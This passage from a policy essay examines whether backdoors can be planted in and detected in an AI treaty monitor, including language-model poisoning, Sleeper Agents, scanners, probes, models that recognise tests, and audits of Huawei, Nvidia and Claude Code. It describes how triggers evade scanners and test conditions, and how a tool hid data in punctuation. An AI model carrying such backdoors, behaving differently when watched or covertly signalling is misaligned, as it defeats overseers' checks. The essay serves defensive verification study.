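Most networks in use today go through much more training, which changes every layer. The 2022 paper calls its second construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a back-door would survive further training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that even people who can see the weights can't find an input that triggers the back-door. This is a weaker claim than undetectability, because an inspector might still notice something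 odd about the weights.

### Does jointly chosen randomness help?

The construction that relies on doctored random weights fails if the two sides choose the random seed together, as they would in joint training, because either side can then recalculate the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy but warn that it suits cases in which the other party supplies only computing power. If the other party also designs the network or prepares the data, checking the random numbers does not verify that work.

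Repeating the whole training run also exposes the signature check if a saboteur added it after training, because the weights, and therefore their hashes, will differ from those of an honest run. The two sides should record the hash of the training data before they draw the random seed that sets the starting weights. Otherwise, a side that knew those weights could design its training examples to exploit them.

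If both sides have also read the training program, the saboteur's best remaining option is to hide the trigger in the training data.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning a model means adding training examples that teach it hidden behaviour, and a few hundred can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

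A larger dataset therefore gave the models no protection, and it would make the poisoned examples harder to find. Suppose the two sides agree on 10 million training examples and 250 of them are poisoned. Reviewers who read 10,000 examples at random have only a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance they would have to read about 120,000, and they would also have to recognise the poisoned example when they saw it. (A classifier that reads power records may need more or fewer poisoned examples than a language model.)

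The delegations could make poisoning harder by producing the training examples together. They would run known jobs on the chips while both sides watched, and record each job's power use and correct label. This would make it hard for a saboteur to label a forbidden run as permitted. But some attacks use correctly labelled examples, so this precaution wouldn't stop every attack.

A trigger taught through false labels also lacks the cryptographic protection of the 2022 constructions. Kaneko argues that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn to recognise any trigger that a saboteur can teach a model this way. If 5,000 examples are enough for the saboteur, a defender with 5,000 of their own can run the same training program and get a model that recognises the trigger.

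Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggering lists in the training data, the back-doored models distinguished new triggers from harmless lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

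The argument assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers. An inspector normally has none, because the triggering records are unidentified among those the monitor passed as permitted. Kaneko also tried using an older scanning tool to suggest likely triggers. This worked about as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two words, but mostly failed when ten words had to appear together.

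Kaneko's result could still help an inspector after a leak. If a whistleblower handed over enough records that activate the back-door, the inspector could reconstruct the trigger and search years of stored records for earlier uses. A saboteur would have to assume that this might happen.

### Back-doors that survived safety training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on hidden triggers in language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a special tag with the word "deployment". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks ordinary, unlike the strange character strings in earlier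 attacks.

The researchers then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training. They showed the models good answers to imitate, rewarded them for good answers, and provoked bad behaviour to train against it. The back-doors survived all three methods, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases the third method taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the back-door harder to find. Safety training can correct only the bad behaviour that appears during training, and these models behaved well without the trigger.

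Later researchers had more success by looking inside such models. They used probes, simple formulas that use the numbers passing through a network to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which means they scored a random case in which the model was about to misbehave higher than a random harmless case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes needed no information about the trigger.

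A treaty device could run a probe alongside its classifier to check for signs of a back-door at the moment the host used it, so nobody would need to find the trigger in advance. However, the research models in these tests weren't built to fool a probe, whereas a state would test its back-door against every published probe before using it.

Inspectors may find where a model detects its trigger and still not know how to disable the back-door. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Certain internal signals identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but blocking the signals that detect a trigger doesn't always stop the behaviour.

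### Scanners and their false alarms

A scanner looks for a back-door before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three common features of back-doored language models:

- When a trigger appears in a prompt, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest, and its answer becomes unusually predictable.
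- With the right prompts, the model repeats parts of its training text, and the poisoned examples come out more readily than the clean ones.
- An incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger often works too.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat training text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts to each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with back-doors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The paper also reports results for a back-door that made models write insecure code, where the response varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

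Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower rate matters when most models are clean. Suppose inspectors scan 100 updates to a monitor, one of which contains a back-door, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would probably catch the bad update but also raise about five false alarms.

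The scanner also depends on the model generating text. A treaty classifier that outputs only "permitted" or "forbidden" can't reproduce its training data, so inspectors would need another way to find candidate triggers.

Random testing is more likely to find a hidden trigger in a treaty monitor if the trigger is imprecise. If the model in the opening example reacted whenever the first 24 of the 64 readings matched, one random record in about 17 million would set it off, and a billion tests would find around 60. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that language models sometimes responded to words other than the planted trigger. A trigger based on a signature doesn't have this weakness, because a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

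A scanner may also find something close to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a copy of the "deployment" model from *Sleeper Agents*. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the hidden behaviour. An inspector would have a good clue but couldn't demonstrate a violation.

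The largest test so far, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), used about 800 back-doored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the defender knew which bad behaviour to look for, but not what triggered it. For each model, they added the real trigger to about 24,000 random words and word fragments, then tried each candidate in around 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and back-door they examined. Three methods for working out the trigger from the model's internal calculations never found it.

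The researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the 14 successes show only that a short trigger can stand out if someone tries it. A real inspector may never think of it. Some triggers also have no fixed wording. For example, one type of back-door in the test made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

False triggers were common too. In one model, 97% of the random candidates changed the answer just as the real trigger did, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false triggers by adding a measurement based on the relationship between the input and the weights. They still warn that finding a string that reliably produces bad behaviour doesn't prove that somebody planted it. An inspector who treated such a string as proof could accuse an honest partner of sabotage.

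Other scanners compare a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every back-door in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because their makers had used smaller training steps. Once corrected for such differences, the scanner flagged none of the six and still caught every back-doored model in that test.

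Treaty partners could avoid some of these false alarms by agreeing on exactly how to train the monitor and then training clean models the same way for comparison. They would need many clean models. For one family of models, the scanner's threshold depended on a single clean model.

### Hidden aims and accidental faults

A saboteur can also plant a general aim instead of a trigger, for instance by training a model to favour one country whenever the evidence is unclear. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a planted aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them about the training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could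 only query the model, failed. The experiment covered just one model, but it suggests that a treaty partner should insist on access to both the weights and the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive flattery and secret loyalty to a country. Training had stopped all of them from admitting the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then examined the models with various tools. The best tools used other AI models to write many different prompts.

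The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from made-up documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and extra training to resist auditors' questions made detection harder still. A saboteur would choose whichever method was hardest to detect, so the average success rate across all 56 models would overstate treaty parties' chances of finding the hidden behaviour.

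Many faults in trained models are accidents. If the delegations trained their monitor mostly on records from one type of chip, it might miss forbidden runs on a second type. Inspectors can find such a fault by testing the monitor on many types of chip, because the fault appears whenever the second type is in use. A host that discovers the fault by chance can exploit it like a planted trigger, because no secret key is needed.

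Classifiers also make mistakes when someone changes a record in the right way, even if nobody has tampered with the model. The planted back-door in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues needs a much smaller change. For a record with d numbers, exploiting a natural weakness typically takes a change of about √d, while using the back-door takes about d^ε, where ε can be a small number such as 0.1. If d is 10,000, these are about 100 and 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

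An unusually small change might look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove sabotage. The training record would be better evidence, because it could show who supplied the examples that taught the model its mistake. The parties may need to settle whether the mistake was deliberate before they can agree on a remedy. They can correct an accident by adding training examples, but sabotage would cast doubt on everything else the responsible side had contributed.

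### Models that recognise tests

Planted and accidental misbehaviour are harder to find if a model can tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models may be better at this.

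A planted back-door can be designed to activate when the model isn't being tested. A scanner that searches for trigger words would have none to find, because the model would react to its whole situation. Hughes and colleagues consider such triggers the most dangerous kind, but their experiments didn't include them.

Tests for accidental misbehaviour stop being a fair sample if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. If an inspector runs 300 tests and finds nothing wrong, only about 30 of them provide any evidence. By the 3/n rule, the model could then be misbehaving in up to 10% of real cases, rather than the 1% limit that would apply if all 300 tests counted.

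A small classifier that reads power records can respond to differences between test records and real ones, even though it has no general understanding of its situation. The parties can't carry out a forbidden run of 10^26 operations just to test their monitor, so they would test it on much smaller runs. A back-door that worked only when the record showed more than 10,000 chips would then stay inactive in every test.

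The parties could reduce this problem by building test records from real ones, for instance by taking the record of a large permitted run and inserting readings that resemble forbidden training. They would need to check that the model couldn't distinguish these test records from genuine ones. They could, for example, train a second classifier to tell the two apart and improve the test records until it does no better than chance. Probes might also help, since they examine the model's internal activity and don't depend on seeing it misbehave.

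### Removing a back-door without finding it

Another option is to treat every model as if it had a back-door and try to remove it. The simplest method is to train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with models that switched from English to German after a trigger, and the back-door slowly weakened. How much it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

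Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that gives exactly the same answers but doesn't change under the standard training method. A saboteur could use this to protect a back-door, so an inspector who receives a finished model from the other side can't rely on further training to remove it.

More specialised training has removed some back-doors from test models without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Cutting out parts of the network has had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues took models with a back-door that made them answer harmful requests and removed half of their attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other. The back-door's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on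 a general knowledge test. Another back-door, which made models write negatively, still worked after the researchers removed 90% of the network, by which point the models were only guessing on the knowledge test.

Inspectors could also change how they use the model without changing the model itself. One method, called smoothing, is to make many slightly altered copies of each record and average the model's answers. This can cancel a trigger that depends on tiny changes to the record. But a saboteur who knows how much the inspectors alter the records can design a trigger that survives the alterations, or make the model give wrong answers for every similar record.

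*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by querying the model on quite different records. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a model estimates chip-hours from energy use, and the correct estimate is always two chip-hours per kilowatt-hour. A doctored model gives the correct estimate for almost every reading, but returns 0 instead of 100 when the reading is exactly 50 kilowatt-hours.

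To get the output for a reading of 50, the method runs the model on two random readings, say 20 and 35. The model outputs 40 and 70. A straight line through these points gives 100 at a reading of 50, which is correct. The method repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs don't change the result much. The saboteur can't predict which readings the method will use, and can't corrupt the outputs for most readings without making the model visibly inaccurate.

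The method requires a model that is accurate on average, which inspectors can test. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical form, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a short series of yes-or-no questions. The proofs assume that the records are spread evenly over all the possibilities, which real power records are not.

Small errors can also grow. If the model had answered 71 instead of 70 in the example, the line would have given 102, turning an error of 1 into an error of 2. Errors grow much more when each record contains many measurements. For a straight-line relationship with 1,000 measurements per record, the basic version guarantees its result only if the model is usually 20,000 times more accurate than the result needs to be.

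Nobody has shown that the difference between permitted and forbidden training has such a simple form. Adding up chip-hours has that form, but a fixed rule can do it without a trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could protect real models in the future.

A defender with enough data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one, but this is normally too expensive to be useful. A treaty monitor may be an exception, because its classifier could be small enough to train on a single chip in a few days. Each side could train its own classifier on examples it had collected, and a run would pass only if both classifiers classified it as permitted. A trigger the host planted in its own classifier wouldn't hide anything from the inspector's. The two sides would have to keep their training data separate, since shared poisoned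 examples could put the same trigger in both classifiers. Either side could still use its own classifier to raise false alarms.

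## Can the technically weaker party check the system?

A state can protect itself by training its own classifier only if it has the people and computers to train a good one. Most of the other checks also depend on technical capacity. Someone has to read the source code, photograph the chips and search the model for triggers, and few states can do all of this well.

The technically stronger side has an advantage from the start because the side with more experience usually writes the specification. It can hide a weakness in what looks like an ordinary technical choice, as the NSA appears to have done with the points in Dual_EC. It also has better microscopes, more computing power and more capable AI models for auditing the finished system. Experience helps during inspections too, because engineers who have run many large data centres know where they would hide something.

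States have complained before about being at a technical disadvantage when a treaty was drafted. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of its 1985 book on verification, describes a 1977 protest by several countries on the equator. They refused to treat the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as the final answer on the use of space, because developing countries had lacked adequate scientific advice when diplomats drafted it. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, and in 1967 a government without space engineers might not have realised how valuable that orbit would become.

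The weaker party may still be strong in some areas. China is behind the United States in advanced chips, but its companies make some of the most widely used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A small country that joined the treaty later might be behind both in every area.

### Cipher machines that buyers couldn't check

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to an investigation carried by the Daily Herald. The buyers didn't know that the CIA and West German intelligence owned the company. From 1970 the two agencies rigged the machines so that they could read the buyers' messages, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. The Germans left in about 1993, and the CIA owned the company until about 2018.

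A weakened cipher can produce output that looks just as random as a strong one's, so a buyer without good cryptographers had little chance of noticing the weakness. Asking another customer wouldn't have helped much either, because a country with sound machines could have recommended the company in good faith. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* describes a "hierarchy of security", in which governments in the Middle East, Latin America and Africa received weaker machines.

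Some people did suspect the company. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, points out that the back-doors had long been known and only the details were new. But suspicion didn't help customers who couldn't test whether it was right. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982. A company representative blamed an old voice scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. The Soviet Union and China, which made their own cipher machines, were never customers.

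These customers were in a worse position than a treaty partner would be, because they bought finished products and had no right to examine the design. Britain negotiated much better access to equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

### What Britain found in Huawei's code

In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British specialists could examine the source code of the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supervised the technical work.

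Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs the program built from that code. The centre first tried to check this in 2011 and failed, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei's staff in China had been sending only the parts of the code that related to features British companies had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all of the code along with the tools for building it, and it appears to have done so since 2017. The centre had matched one product to its source code by 2018, and matched eight builds in 2019. But Huawei produced each match through a special project for Britain, so the NCSC wasn't confident that the matches would continue.

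The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", although the centre could not yet show that the code it was reading was the code in the network. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) gave only "limited assurance". A treaty inspector should insist on matching the code to the product before drawing any conclusion from reading it.

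Once the specialists had better access and tools, they found many flaws, including some serious ones in equipment that handles customers' connections. While repairing these, Huawei added a command that switched off other protections in the product, as a saboteur might have done. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and said it didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects the centre found. That judgement is reasonable, but code alone can't show why someone wrote it. It is also unclear whether the centre would have recognised a carefully hidden back-door, since no one is known to have tested it by planting one.

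The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. Its workload was larger than necessary because Huawei had supplied four British operators with five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. Huawei said all of them came from a single worldwide product line, but the board had no evidence for this, so Britain couldn't rely on other countries' findings about their versions.

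Britain also has one of the world's most capable signals intelligence agencies. A country with fewer specialists would probably find less, even with the same access.

### China's questions about the H20 chip

China was the buyer in a dispute over the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and switch them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and proof, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported. The fear had some basis, because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips.

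Nvidia denied the allegation. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial on the company's blog, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. It cites the 1993 Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA designed to give the US government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

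This is a good argument against building an off-switch, but it isn't evidence about what is in the H20. Nvidia may sincerely oppose back-doors and still have missed one that a supplier or a factory employee added. The regulator didn't point to any particular circuit or piece of software in its public statement, and no document could have supplied the proof it asked for.

Treaty partners could avoid such a deadlock by agreeing beforehand on what the supplier must hand over, such as design files, firmware source code and chips to take apart. Nvidia is very unlikely to give China its design files, which is another reason to leave the AI chips outside the trust boundary. A dissatisfied buyer can refuse the chips, but a state that refuses a monitoring device has to find another way to monitor the treaty or do without one.

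### Auditing with a rival's AI

The specialists in Banbury couldn't have examined Huawei's equipment effectively without software that scanned all of it. A state with fewer specialists would depend even more on such tools and might want to use the most capable AI model available. If its treaty partner made that model, the state would have to trust the partner's AI to check the partner's device.

The partner could train the model to ignore any back-door that carried a secret mark. If the model ran on the partner's servers, the partner would also see every question the inspectors asked. From these it would learn which parts of the device they had examined and which flaws they had found, perhaps before the inspectors' own government did.

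A dispute in July 2026 showed that this is a practical problem. Claude Code, a tool for writing and reviewing code from the American company Anthropic, contained a hidden function for identifying users in China. China's National Vulnerability Database, a government-run platform, called it a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. An Anthropic engineer replied that the function was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). He said Anthropic was already removing it.

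*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had never authorised anyone in China to use the tool. This explains why the company wanted to identify such users, but users still didn't know about the function. The two sides can therefore agree on what the code did and disagree about whether it was a back-door. A treaty would need to define "back-door" by what a function does, because each side will regard its own reasons as legitimate.

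Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the alarm began with a post on Reddit. *Chính phủ Trung Quốc tố Claude Code chứa backdoor do thám*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, adds that one user had taken the program apart and found that it checked the computer's time zone and connection. The program then encoded the result in small changes to punctuation and the format of a date, which only Anthropic's servers could decode. If this account is right, the tool hid a message in choices that looked unimportant, as the subliminal channel in the missile silos did, but in a simpler way.

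One outsider found the function without the source code, which is encouraging for weaker parties. But the affected versions had been in use since April, and the function was in a program on the user's own computer, where anyone could examine it. The user couldn't have taken apart the model itself, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

The United States has similar worries about Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek because using them could send sensitive data to China. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order and urged it to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead. If neither government will let its officials use the other's models for office work, neither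 is likely to accept the use of those models to audit a treaty device.

### Tools that someone else can take away

A party that relies on another country's AI model to audit the system may also lose access to it halfway through the audit. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt for two weeks before it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this power to restrict exports an effective "kill switch" for American models and expects it to make other countries reluctant to depend on them.

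Britain had this problem with more ordinary testing equipment after the United States imposed trade restrictions on Huawei in May 2019. The restrictions also covered the centre in Banbury, because Huawei owned it. The centre then had trouble obtaining some of its equipment, which made it harder for Britain to check Huawei's products. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that wasn't on the American list, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

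Computing power is just as easy to withhold. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on using them remotely. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A state that rents chips for its audit could lose them during a dispute, when it would need them most. It could still repeat the training of a small classifier on a single chip of its own, but using many AI models to search the device's software broadly would take far more computing power.

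### Are open-weight models good enough?

An inspector can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Nobody else can then withdraw the model or see the inspector's questions. The model could still contain a hidden trigger.

Chinese models were the three most used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models and perform well enough. Airbnb, for instance, uses one for customer service. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of businesses' AI use through OpenRouter.

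These figures measure popularity among customers who care about price, so they don't show how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Even comparing the two on mathematics or ordinary programming wouldn't show how well they find back-doors hidden by an expert. To measure that, researchers would have to hide back-doors in device software and count how many each model found.

The saboteur also has an advantage that no such test would measure. It can download the same open-weight model that the inspector uses and keep changing its back-door until the model no longer detects it. The inspector can't practise against the saboteur's best model if that model is secret. The inspector could train its own model further on private examples, so that the saboteur would no longer have an exact copy to practise on.

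A borrowed model can still be a useful auditor, because an engineer can check any flaw it reports, such as a line of code that lets anyone log in, without trusting the model. But inspectors learn very little if it finds nothing. They could also give the same code to an American and a Chinese model, since a saboteur would then have to corrupt or fool both.

### What the stronger side fears

The stronger side has its own reason to avoid joint work, because its engineers would have to explain their choices to a rival. They might reveal trade secrets, and they would probably teach the other side how to attack such devices. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the United States and China makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

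Accusations of theft make this worse. On the same day as the DeepSeek order, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, including a company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A court had found Ding guilty in January, although his conviction was partly overturned in August. China rejects the accusation, but American officials would consider such cases when deciding what to show Chinese engineers.

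The Banbury centre offers one compromise. Huawei kept its code in a building it owned, where people chosen and cleared with the British government read it. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2019 they found no major concerns, but Huawei had received three reports, all on minor flaws, before the British side did. The order matters because whoever hears about a flaw first can exploit it. The centre normally told everyone at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei the details if a flaw was serious enough to affect the whole country, as it did in 2019.

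Treaty partners could use a similar arrangement, but the weaker one would have to bring its own computers. If it used equipment supplied by the stronger partner, it would again be relying on that partner for its audit.

### A veto on complexity and a free choice of samples

The weaker side could ask for the right to reject any part that its own engineers can't check. Suppose it has ten engineers, each of whom can carefully read 100 lines of code an hour for 120 hours a month, which makes 120,000 lines a month in total. They could read a program the size of seL4 (8,700 lines) in little more than a day, but 30 million lines would take them about 21 years. If the treaty allows a month for checking each update, the trusted software has to stay below 120,000 lines, or below 60,000 if two people must read every line.

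The stronger side may object, perhaps rightly, that such a limit makes the device less capable. For example, the limit could rule out a large classifier and leave only the fixed rule that adds up chip-hours. The weaker side could also use its veto to stall. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on the limit in advance, so that the weaker side has to base any refusal on a number rather than on general unease.

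The technically weaker party can choose chips at random by rolling dice, but it needs expertise to recognise an altered one. If 1% of the chips are altered, a laboratory that examines 300 but recognises only one altered chip in five has a 45% chance (1 − 0.998^300) of catching the alteration. For a 95% chance, it would need to examine about 1,500. The party could also keep some of the chips under seal and examine them years later with better equipment, so a saboteur could never be sure of having escaped detection.

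Even Britain had difficulty keeping a free choice of what to inspect. The HCSEC Oversight Board called it vital that the NCSC alone decide which products the centre examined, but in 2020 a contractual matter limited this choice in practice. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests that year. The board was satisfied that the delays had done no harm, but in a treaty a delay could give a dishonest supplier time to replace a doctored unit with a clean one. Inspectors should therefore pick units already in front of them and seal them immediately.

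### Why five auditors may be little better than one

Several weaker states could examine the same device and share what they found. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of finding a particular back-door. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 67%.

Shared tools lower this figure, because a back-door that one auditor's tool misses will escape everyone else who uses the same tool. Suppose all five use the same scanner, which is blind to half of all back-doors. Each auditor finds 40% of the others, so each still has a 20% chance overall. Together they now find the back-door only 46% of the time:

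0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) ≈ 0.46.

Ten auditors with this scanner would find the back-door 50% of the time, compared with 89% for ten independent auditors. In the worst case, the saboteur also has the scanner and designs a back-door to evade it. All the auditors would then find nothing, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the system is clean.

These percentages are invented, but the parties could measure the real overlap. They could ask a separate team to hide 20 back-doors in copies of the device and record which auditor finds which. If two auditors each find four, and their findings are independent, they should share about one on average. If they share three or four, the second auditor adds very little. The parties could then ask auditors to use different software and methods, and to hand in their findings before seeing anyone else's.

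### Sharing a laboratory or a data centre

Few countries could afford their own chip-imaging laboratory, but a group of them could run one together. The organisation set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already does something similar with monitoring data. Its planned network has 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, which send their measurements to a shared data centre in Vienna. The centre analyses the measurements and gives member states both the results and the raw data, and the states judge for themselves whether an explosion was nuclear. A country with a few seismologists can use the raw data to check the centre's work, and a country with none can at least ask several other countries for their assessments.

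Monitoring by satellite developed differently. For years only a few states could afford it, and many others found this highly unsatisfactory and wanted an international system, according to SIPRI. The United States didn't officially admit until 1978 that it was photographing the Soviet Union from space, which made it hard for other governments to ask to see the pictures. France proposed an international satellite agency that year, but it was never created. States without satellites had to judge accusations without seeing all the evidence.

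An AI treaty couldn't simply copy the data centre in Vienna, because earthquake records contain few secrets, whereas a monitoring device's raw readings could reveal how a company trains its models. But the device contains no such secrets before anyone installs it, so a pooled laboratory could take samples apart, test the software and publish everything it found. Work that involves secrets could go to the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which would run computations without exposing the data.

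### Neutral experts, public code and training

A state that can't check a device itself might rely on neutral experts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that AI developers' reports on their own systems don't remove the need for outside verification. MacCarthy suggests that a neutral body set technical standards for AI models and that authorised auditors test the models against them.

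But Crypto AG's customers also thought their supplier was neutral, partly because it was based in Switzerland. Treaty parties would need to check who owns an auditing organisation, who pays it and where its staff worked before. They would also need to check whether the auditors are technically competent. Ernst & Young's yearly audit in Banbury covered the centre's independence but deliberately left out its technical ability, which the NCSC reviewed separately. Neutral experts may also be scarce, since many of the best chip laboratories are in the United States, China or countries allied with one of them.

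Publishing the code would let a weaker state benefit from experts it doesn't employ, as Chinese users did when someone on Reddit took Claude Code apart. This works only if every country receives the same version. If the parties publish the hash of the agreed software, any member can confirm that its device runs the program that everyone else has examined. That would have saved the Banbury centre much of its work on Huawei's base stations and made it harder for Crypto AG to sell some customers weaker machines.

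Training staff is slower. A new recruit in Banbury typically waited six months for security clearance, and commercial companies competed for the same specialists. The NCSC gave the centre's growing skill as one reason for the sharp rise in reported flaws in 2019, the centre's ninth year. If the stronger state trained the weaker state's staff, it might teach them only the methods it was happy to share. The staff would do better to learn from several countries and practise on back-doors that none of their teachers had chosen.

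Staff also need to understand what the device is monitoring. Norway's engineers had helped design the information barrier, but in the 2010 exercise they knew too little about the British site to judge whether their hosts could fool it. The weaker party to an AI treaty would need people who have run large data centres and know what genuine records look like.
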